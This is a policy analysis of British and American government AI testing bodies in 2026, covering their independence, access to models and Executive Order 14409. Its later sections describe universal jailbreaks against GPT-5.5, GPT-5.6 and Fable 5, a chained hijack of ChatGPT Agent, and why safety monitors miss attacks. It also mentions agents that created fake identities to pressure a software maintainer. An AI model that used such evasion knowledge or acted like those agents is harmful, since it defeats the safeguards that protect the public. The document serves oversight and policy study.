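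British politicians and their advisers already commonly move from government to AI companies. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, now advises Microsoft and Anthropic. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs. These moves make it easier for sceptics to doubt the government's independence from the companies, but they do not show that the institute's results were biased, because neither man tested models.

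A long ban on joining developers would reduce conflicts of interest but also put off recruits. The engineer who gave up $610,000 for a two-year tour could lose another $500,000 if a one-year ban left them without work. A better rule would take testers off a developer's models as soon as they began discussing a job there, and have a colleague with no ties to the company check their recent work. A team of 100 can usually find such a colleague, but a team of 20 may have only one person who understands the test.

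## Can a publicly funded body stay independent of the government above it?

Rules on owning shares in developers and later working for them can keep testers independent of those companies. These rules do not protect a safety body from the government, which appoints its head, controls its website and can tell its staff what to publish. In 2026 the Trump administration reportedly used all three powers over the American centre, though much of the public information about this comes from anonymous sources.

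### The American centre from April to November 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and he was out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

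*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from an unnamed Commerce official, who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him to test frontier models.

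On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test new models before release. Later that month the web page with the details disappeared. Visitors first saw an error message and were then redirected to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Reuters could not establish why the page was removed. The deletion is not evidence that the agreements ended, but the public lost the government's account of what the three companies had promised. Microsoft described its agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

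On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. According to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the newspaper cited "multiple people familiar with the matter". Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while officials implement the president's June executive order on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

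Fall resigned in July after about three months. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the resignation, citing two unnamed sources, and a Commerce spokesperson then confirmed it to MeriTalk. The department gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

Democrats in Congress sent the administration two letters in August. In the first, five senators asked who decides that a model is too risky, what part CAISI plays, and whether outside experts could help with the tests (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the second, ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the specific justification for the two directors' departures, the deleted page and the blocked reports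 (Khanna, 2026). Citing press reports, Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, but MeriTalk and Mitchell both describe Fall's departure as a resignation.

In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that six months earlier, at about the time Burns left, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

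In a looser version that ABC News published in November, two unnamed former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In both versions, control was moving towards the White House, but together they leave it unclear whether anyone had formally changed jobs.

### What the centre stopped publishing

ABC News also wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Transformer made the broader claim that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Both claims are wrong as general statements. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's news page also lists an assessment of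 GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and new guidance on measuring uplift and preparing for incidents.

Before June, CAISI had published evaluations of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It published these three reports on Chinese models in the about eight months before the reported order and three more in the six months after it, so it apparently never stopped publishing on Chinese models.

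The order therefore probably applied to American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) fits this reading, because it gives Kimi K3's results in detail but groups the best American models together without naming them. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. The GLM-5.2 summary names two American models for comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but both were already several months old.

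The reported order would have changed little that outsiders could see. NIST's news page lists no report devoted to an American model between June 2025, when the centre became CAISI, and the order. The last one listed is a joint test with the British institute from the Biden years. The page is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation. Still, officials may have blocked reports that CAISI was about to start publishing, rather than a regular series. Nothing on the page suggests that CAISI has begun publishing reports on American models since.

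Americans can still read government test results for leading American models such as GPT-5.5, but they have to get them from Britain.

CAISI seems to have stopped reporting on censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna wrote, relying on a press report, that the centre no longer publishes them. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, since they cover general ability, hacking, biology and resistance to attack but not censorship. The omission is hard to explain as a favour to American companies, which would benefit from evidence that a Chinese rival censors its answers. CAISI is a small office that had lost staff, and it may have had other priorities.

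The administration could have had a good reason for a pause. The June order created a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and officials may have wanted to settle what was secret before a civilian office published anything more. A report that explained how a model broke into widely used software would help criminals do the same. However, UK AISI has shown that testers can publish success rates and the length of an attack while keeping the method secret.

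Withholding reports misleads the public even when every published report is accurate. Suppose developers release 100 models, 20 of them with a serious fault. A centre tests half of them, including 10 of the faulty ones, and makes no mistakes. Officials publish the 40 clean reports and hold back the 10 bad ones. Of the 60 models without a published report, 20 are faulty, and nobody outside government can tell the 10 that failed from the 50 the centre never tested. A public list of the models tested would show which reports were missing, even if it gave no results.

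### Closeness to the White House

ABC News reported that some people who follow the centre think a closer tie to the president's staff could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in summer 2026 partly support this view. Transformer described CAISI as having some of the best technical talent in Washington but only a peripheral role in the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Testers who report directly to Kratsios and Cairncross may find it easier to get their results to the officials who make such decisions. The centre had not received the extra money by November.

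Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. So far, reports from Washington describe officials withholding findings rather than rewriting them. The Trump administration has been friendly to the AI industry in general but hostile to Anthropic, so a tester close to the White House might feel pressure not only to clear one company's model but also to condemn another's. Either would damage the centre's credibility, and readers could be as suspicious of a harsh report on a company the administration dislikes as of a favourable report on one it likes.

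Both views could be right, because the hopeful one is mainly about influence and the critics' is mainly about credibility. A president may reasonably overrule the testers, since weighing the risk of cyberattacks against the benefits of a new model is a political judgement. But the public can judge that decision only if it knows what the testers found. The danger in the new arrangement is that the same officials could make the decision and control what the public learns about the evidence.

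A government might not need to give an order to influence such a body. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American intelligence staff are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. CAISI's staff saw a new director leave after four days, reportedly because of a former employer. That gave them reason to be careful if they had worked for a company that officials disliked or had an unwelcome result to report. The former officials who spoke in November asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Their request is weak evidence of fear inside the centre, but it is consistent with Curlee's argument.

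### Britain's institute inside a ministry

UK AISI is even closer to its government. It is part of a ministry and has no founding statute. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as the institute's chief technology officer, and Beaumont came from GCHQ. Transformer cites these ties among the reasons for the institute's influence across government.

Ministers have openly steered what the institute studies, including when they renamed it in 2025. The American government has done much the same with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside partners that NIST organises. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name and turned towards innovation and adoption, in line with the president's action plan, The National reported. Such changes do not necessarily make test results less reliable, but they affect what testers examine, and a body cannot warn the public about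 a danger it has stopped studying.

The institute has published findings that were awkward for itself and for developers whose cooperation it needs. One was its account of the July incident. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents in that incident had created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. A ministry that wanted only good news would probably have delayed the institute's account.

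British ministers also gain from the institute's reputation. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had made many other countries keen to work with Britain, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A government that uses the institute's work in diplomacy has a reason to protect the institute's reputation, but the same interest could lead ministers to prefer dramatic findings to dull ones.

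This record does not yet include a harsh report on London-based Google DeepMind, or on a system the government had just bought for its own offices. Those would be the hardest tests of independence, because they would cause a British minister more trouble than a bad result for an American company, which causes fairly little.

UK AISI's protections come mostly from ordinary civil service rules. Open competition for its posts makes it hard for a minister to install a favourite or reject a director because of a former employer. A code of conduct obliges civil servants to give advice based on the evidence. The budget plan to 2030 makes a sudden cut less likely. None of this gives the institute a right to publish. A minister could probably delay a report quietly, and outsiders cannot tell from the institute's public output whether that has ever happened.

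Joint work gives the findings some extra protection. AISI put the Kimi K3 assessment on its website, and NIST published it in Washington, so neither government could easily have suppressed the results alone. This protection exists only if each partner is free to publish without the other's consent.

### Which protection answers which threat

A law that only establishes a body leaves most threats to its independence in place, though reformers often propose a founding law as the solution to political interference.

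| Threat | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials abolish the body or change its mission | A founding statute that lists its duties | They leave it in place but ignore it |
| Officials remove a director they dislike | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons | The director resigns, or the post stays empty |
| Officials hold back a report | A legal duty to publish | They classify the findings |
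| Officials threaten the budget | Money committed for several years | A new government reopens the settlement |
| Officials refuse to explain what they did | Oversight by the legislature | The majority party chooses not to ask |

Transformer argues that writing the American centre into law, as a bill before the House would do, would help protect it from political influence and make it harder to abolish. But a statute does not automatically protect the people who work under it. Congress created NIST by law in 1901, but the White House still intervened in the leadership of a centre inside it. A law would have needed specific rules on dismissal and publication to change the events of 2026.

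A fixed term helps only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the statute adds "unless sooner removed", and President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Congress could allow dismissal only for neglect or misconduct, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule of that kind for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It is uncertain whether that ruling would apply to a testing centre with no power to regulate.

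Even a strong rule might not have helped Burns, because his term would not have begun if he was still completing the formalities, as the Commerce Department's account suggests. A fixed term also could not have made Fall stay. A law could at least set a deadline for filling the vacancy, which had lasted 16 weeks when ABC News reported on it.

The labour bureau also shows why a duty to publish may matter more than job security for the director. The bureau announces its report dates in advance, so people notice if a report is missing. It lost its commissioner in 2025 but still issued the next jobs report on the scheduled day. AI testers can't set dates a year ahead because they don't know when developers will release models, but they could promise to publish a short summary within a fixed number of days after each release.

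A duty to publish would need an exception for dangerous details, and officials could stretch that exception to cover anything embarrassing. One safeguard would be to send the full report to senior members of both parties on the relevant committees whenever the centre withheld part of it from the public. Another would be to have the centre's director, not the White House, decide what to remove and give a written reason. Compulsory publication could also make developers less willing to hand over models voluntarily. A summary with the main scores but no trade secrets would reduce that risk, though not remove it.

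Funding committed for several years protects a body against gradual political pressure. A director who needs a new appropriation every autumn has a reason to avoid annoying the officials who write the budget request. This is less of a concern for UK AISI's director. But secure funding would not have kept the testing agreements online or gotten a blocked report released.

Legislators can force officials to explain themselves only if they have the power to demand an answer. In early 2026 two Democrats on the House science committee asked NIST about its new limits on foreign researchers. NIST let two deadlines pass without answering, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *NIST misses second U.S. House members' deadline to explain limits* (2026). As members of the minority party, neither they nor the Democrats who wrote in August could compel testimony. Budd belonged to the majority party, but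 a letter from one senator does not bind the White House either. A committee majority can issue subpoenas, hold hearings and attach conditions to the centre's money, so the strength of this protection changes with elections.

Congress could start by requiring the American centre to list every model it has tested, within perhaps 90 days of the model's release. The list would need almost no extra staff and would give attackers nothing they could use. It would also let a senator or a journalist ask for a specific missing report.

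## Do government testers see models before release, and how much do they see?

A list of tested models would also show how many of them American testers saw before the public did. So far the centre has given only a total, which does not separate models tested before release from those already public. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). That is about two a month if the count started with the first American access agreements in August 2024.

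### From the Bletchley promise to signed agreements

Developers first promised governments early access at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In the chair's statement on safety testing, governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The promise was not binding, and nobody defined access, so a developer might have kept it by handing over a complete model or by giving a few testers an early account.

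Progress was slow. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if testers found a risk. In April, Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the British institute test its next models, and that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without such a test. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that early testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

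Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. The American institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agreements were to give the institute each company's major new models before and after release.

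The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by OpenAI's o1. They published their Sonnet results on 19 November 2024, 28 days after Anthropic released the model, and their o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI's release. The developers could use the findings before launch, but customers couldn't see them when deciding whether to adopt a model on its first day.

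Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced agreements with CAISI in May 2026, 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements allow testing before and after release, let CAISI work in classified settings, and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities, but the public cannot compare the old terms with the new ones.

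An agreement does not prove that a developer shares every model before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. When 60 British parliamentarians complained that August, Google told Time magazine that UK AISI was among the model's outside testers, but did not say whether the institute tested it before release. The timing is clearer for Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed only after anyone could download it.

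Access can also vary within one government. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Three weeks later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testers had the model, but the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not, and the White House was still negotiating, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Mitchell reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI. A testing body that developers already trust can therefore help the rest of its government get access to a model quickly.

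### What each kind of access lets testers conclude

At its most limited, access may be only a briefing. Before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the US government, according to the company's statement in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI may have shown officials a working model or only slides. Officials who see only slides learn what the developer believes about its model but cannot check it.

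Deeper access can reverse testers' conclusions about a model. Suppose they send a new model 100 requests for help with a dangerous task. They get two useful answers through the public product, so the model looks fairly safe. The developer then provides a version without safeguards, which gives useful answers to 60 of the same requests. The model itself is dangerous, and the safeguards were blocking 58 of those answers.

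The developer next shows the testers the reasoning of its safety monitor, a second model that reads each conversation and decides whether to block it. In 50 of the 58 cases, the monitor reacted to a single suspicious word, which a criminal could leave out. Without seeing that reasoning, the testers might have needed weeks of guessing to find the weakness, or might have missed it.

| What testers receive | What they can learn | What they still cannot tell |
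|---|---|---|
| A briefing | What the developer believes | Whether the developer is right |
| The public product | How easily an ordinary user can misuse it | Whether a failed attempt shows a weak model or a good filter |
| An early version | Whether a dangerous ability is already present | How able the released version will be |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the released safeguards work |
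| The safeguards' design and the monitor's reasoning | Why an attack failed and how to get round the block | Whether the developer will keep the same settings after launch |

Edwards reported that developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models that would not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. That month, Anthropic said it had given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of one system, from unprotected to fully guarded, along with the scores its filters assigned to requests. But developers still do not tell UK AISI how they train their newest models, so its testers mostly have to judge a model by its behaviour.

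Access to use a model is different from access to test it. An NSA analyst who searches for software flaws with a commercial model learns something about what the model can do, but may have no right to remove its filters or report on them. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that it wanted "access to all the models", but he did not say which kind of access he meant. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) lists several possibilities, including a company-run service and a copy inside a government system.

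Public accounts seldom say how many days testers had. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American institutes wrote that they had limited time and that more time could have changed their conclusions. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days for work that had once taken months, though the report was not specifically about government testers. A few days may be enough to run prewritten cyber tasks, because many attempts can run at once, but they are not enough to check in a laboratory whether a model's biological instructions work.

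### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, which set the first federal limit on how long the government has with a new model. The final order gave it 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Under the White House order, several agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that score. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

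The 30 days end when the first partners receive the model, so testers may have longer before the general public gets it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the order's terms.

Only hacking ability brings a model under the order. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also gives CAISI a small role. The agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, when they design the benchmark and the access scheme, but NIST's director is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult for the decision on a particular model.

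A developer cannot entirely opt out. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post reported by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA can label a model as covered without the developer's consent, using a test the developer can neither see nor contest. The developer can choose only whether to hand over access. In practice, the NSA can apply the label mainly to models that are already on sale or that it already uses, because it cannot test an unreleased model unless someone gives it a copy.

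The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. More tests by the same team would not solve this. If a faulty scaffold cuts a model's success rate from 30% to 10%, another hundred attempts with that scaffold will still give a rate of about 10%. A second team with its own scaffold might discover the fault.

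The order partly addresses this by requiring the NSA's director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. These officials could object to a decision, but they could not easily tell from a report that the testers had used a poor scaffold. There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train models to do well or badly on a published test, and its tasks might help attackers. NIST describes the testing centre's role as leading unclassified evaluations, so another body had to take charge of a classified test.

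NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the order. It argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous level of ability is a sounder basis for reviewing models than the amount of computing used in training, which President Biden's 2023 order largely relied on. The amount of computing is easy to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do.

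This is a good argument for having a benchmark, but not an argument against the Federation's proposal, which would keep one and have federally funded research centres check the NSA's work. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order sets none. A hospital network that wants early access to defend itself currently cannot know what would qualify it.

### The unpublished framework

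The order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, but the official would not say what the scheme contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed selected companies the next day and did not plan to publish the document.

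Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Mitchell reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risks. The government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They reportedly asked for versions as close as possible to public release.

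Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the released version but leaves less time to fix problems. A developer that learns of a serious fault a week before launch must choose between a delay and a hurried fix. Testing an early version first and repeating the key tests on the final one would avoid much of this difficulty but take more of the testers' time.

In September, Mitchell reported that the White House had not let even participants in the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so companies were relying partly on memory. Sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. One described the definition of a covered model as little more than the government telling companies that they would know one when they built it. Accounts differ on how much the industry had seen before the meeting. Semafor reported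 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, while Mitchell's sources described an earlier draft that companies had sent back with changes.

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But around the end of October, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

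It is also unclear how far the scheme is operating. Kosiba's remarks in August did not show that any company had handed over an unreleased model under it. Semafor had reported that the scheme would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, its practical effect may be small.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had since agreed, in a separate arrangement with the White House, to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat under which auditors filed many false pollution reports.

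### What is access worth if a developer can withdraw it?

Voluntary access is valuable while it lasts, and developers get free expert help and some reassurance for their customers. Cooperation also causes little delay if the review fits into time the developer needs anyway. Suppose a company needs 20 days between finishing a model and giving it to its first partners. A 30-day review that begins on the first of those days would delay that handover by 10 days, while the 90-day review in the earlier draft would have delayed it by 70. The shorter limit leaves testers less time, but a company under pressure from rivals is much more likely to accept it.

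Developers are most likely to refuse access when testing matters most. They have little reason to refuse a test they expect to pass, but more if they suspect a serious fault or a rival is about to launch. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that participants may face probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that a government store of such secrets would attract attackers. A company could cite either concern sincerely or as an excuse.

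Both Anthropic and the government have already interrupted access to models. Anthropic's pause in outside cyber testing in 2026 was a reasonable precaution, but a developer with a worse motive could do the same. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's export-control dispute with Anthropic.

That dispute is the main reason some critics no longer regard the American scheme as voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and Just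 Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed it without a statute. But a company may still share a model because it fears what could happen if it refuses.

Pressure of this kind probably makes a developer less likely to withhold a model altogether, but it is less useful for obtaining deeper access. Officials can tell whether a company has delivered a model, but not whether its engineers have explained every weakness they know about. The detailed help that OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers in 2025 depended on staff at both companies wanting the tests to succeed. A company that cooperates out of fear may hand over only what the government asked for.

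The framework also leaves out open-weight models, where testing before release could do the most good. A developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after launch, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exclusion is easier to defend while open models are less capable than closed ones, as Kimi K3 was in the joint British and American cyber tests.

Britain's position is weaker because it depends on foreign companies and now perhaps on a foreign government's permission. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments at all. If UK AISI counted as a trusted partner, it might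 have to wait until the American review was over. Otherwise, it could lose early access to some of the models it was founded to test, even if their developers were willing to share them.

The EU's AI Act lets its AI Office require developers to give it access to their models. Without a similar law, Britain and the United States could still make withdrawal more visible by writing access agreements that require developers to give 60 days' public notice before ending them. System cards could also state when government testers received a model, which version they had and whether its safeguards were on. Readers could then judge how much to rely on a government test, even if the results stayed secret.

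## Do developers fix what government testers find?

Developers have usually tried to fix the faults government testers reported, sometimes within a day. They have been less successful at stopping the same testers from finding new ones. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI's products between May 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI wrote much of it.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI staff early access so they could learn how the system was built, and they attacked it after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws they found. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used these flaws to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

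CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A conventional security team might have dismissed the flaws as useless, and AI specialists might never have noticed them. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

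This is the clearest public case of a repair, partly because the flaws were conventional software flaws. Such a flaw is in a particular piece of code, so engineers can change the code and check that the attack no longer works. But CAISI found these flaws in a product that people were already using, so there was some exposure despite early access.

### Biological safeguards in 2025

From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

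UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its rules, and others to give extra training to its classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous content. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks from the reports to measure and improve its monitoring, so one report could help protect against related attacks.

OpenAI said it "triaged" the reports, meaning it sorted them by seriousness. It did not say that it fixed everything, and it gave no count of fixes.

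According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. The difficulty of the next attack is a better measure of progress than the number of faults fixed. OpenAI's testing of its biological safeguards also included more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns, so UK AISI probably deserves only part of the credit.

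### An unverified fix for GPT-5.5

UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, The Decoder reported. But a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version of the safeguards worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

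The repair may have worked, but customers received a model whose safeguards had failed an independent test, and no independent tester had confirmed that the new version would pass. A developer can avoid this by giving the tester time to repeat the attack on the final version before releasing it.

### GPT-5.6: three kinds of attacker

GPT-5.6 is the most useful case because three kinds of attacker tested its safeguards: OpenAI's own automated search, four private firms and UK AISI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, gives results for each.

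OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks used more computing than a single Nvidia A100 chip could do in 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI then tried its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known software vulnerabilities.

With the safeguards' blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

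That final 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI had studied and adjusted its safeguards to stop. It shows that the repair worked, but is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop an attack OpenAI had never seen.

The private firms began on 3 June and tested for more than a month. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see immediately how its classifiers had labelled each request. OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch.

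UK AISI had similar access and also received the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in each of several rounds of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, a weaker claim than it made about the private firms' findings. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI still made the model generally available, after a delay the US government requested.

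Without UK AISI's results, a reader of the system card might reasonably conclude that the safeguards were close to secure, because OpenAI had reduced the success rate of its best attack to zero and repaired every fault that outside firms had reported. UK AISI's results rule out that conclusion, and correcting such impressions is a large part of a public tester's value. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results.

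### Why new jailbreaks keep appearing

A safeguard learns from examples to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones. Training it on a reported jailbreak makes it better at catching that jailbreak and similar ones, but a different one may still get through. Telling requests apart is especially hard in cybersecurity, because people who defend software often ask for the same things as people who attack it.

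OpenAI's measurements fit this explanation. On deliberately difficult test sets, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological material but only 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material. The share it missed was almost four times as large for cyber material. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but the gap could help explain why UK AISI saw more lasting progress in 2025 than in 2026.

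A monitor that misses a fifth of dangerous material can still be useful, because OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack has ten harmful steps and the monitor has an independent 19.4% chance of missing each one, the whole attack would go undetected about once in 13 million attempts. This calculation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, because a trick that gets past the monitor at the first step will probably get past it at the tenth. One universal jailbreak is therefore much more worrying than many isolated failures.

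Criminals would probably need longer than UK AISI did to find a jailbreak. They cannot read the monitor's reasoning or see the classifiers' labels, and OpenAI may ban their accounts while they experiment. But they can keep trying for months after the official tests have ended. OpenAI has said it will also keep testing and fix jailbreaks as people report them.

Stronger safeguards can also make a model less useful. OpenAI estimates that those on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but it admits that they also obstruct legitimate users. A developer could stop nearly all cyber jailbreaks by refusing every question about security, but the people who protect hospitals and banks would then lose the model's help. Developers therefore still have to decide how much risk to accept after testers report what they found.

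### Fable 5 and its unfinished test

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, while UK AISI was still testing the model's cyber safeguards. US restrictions three days later led to the model's withdrawal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the institute's interim findings. Within a few hours, testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful requests. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but not to complete a long task reliably.

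Anthropic wrote that it planned to improve the safeguards over time and continue working with UK AISI. It did not describe any fix made before launch in response to these findings.

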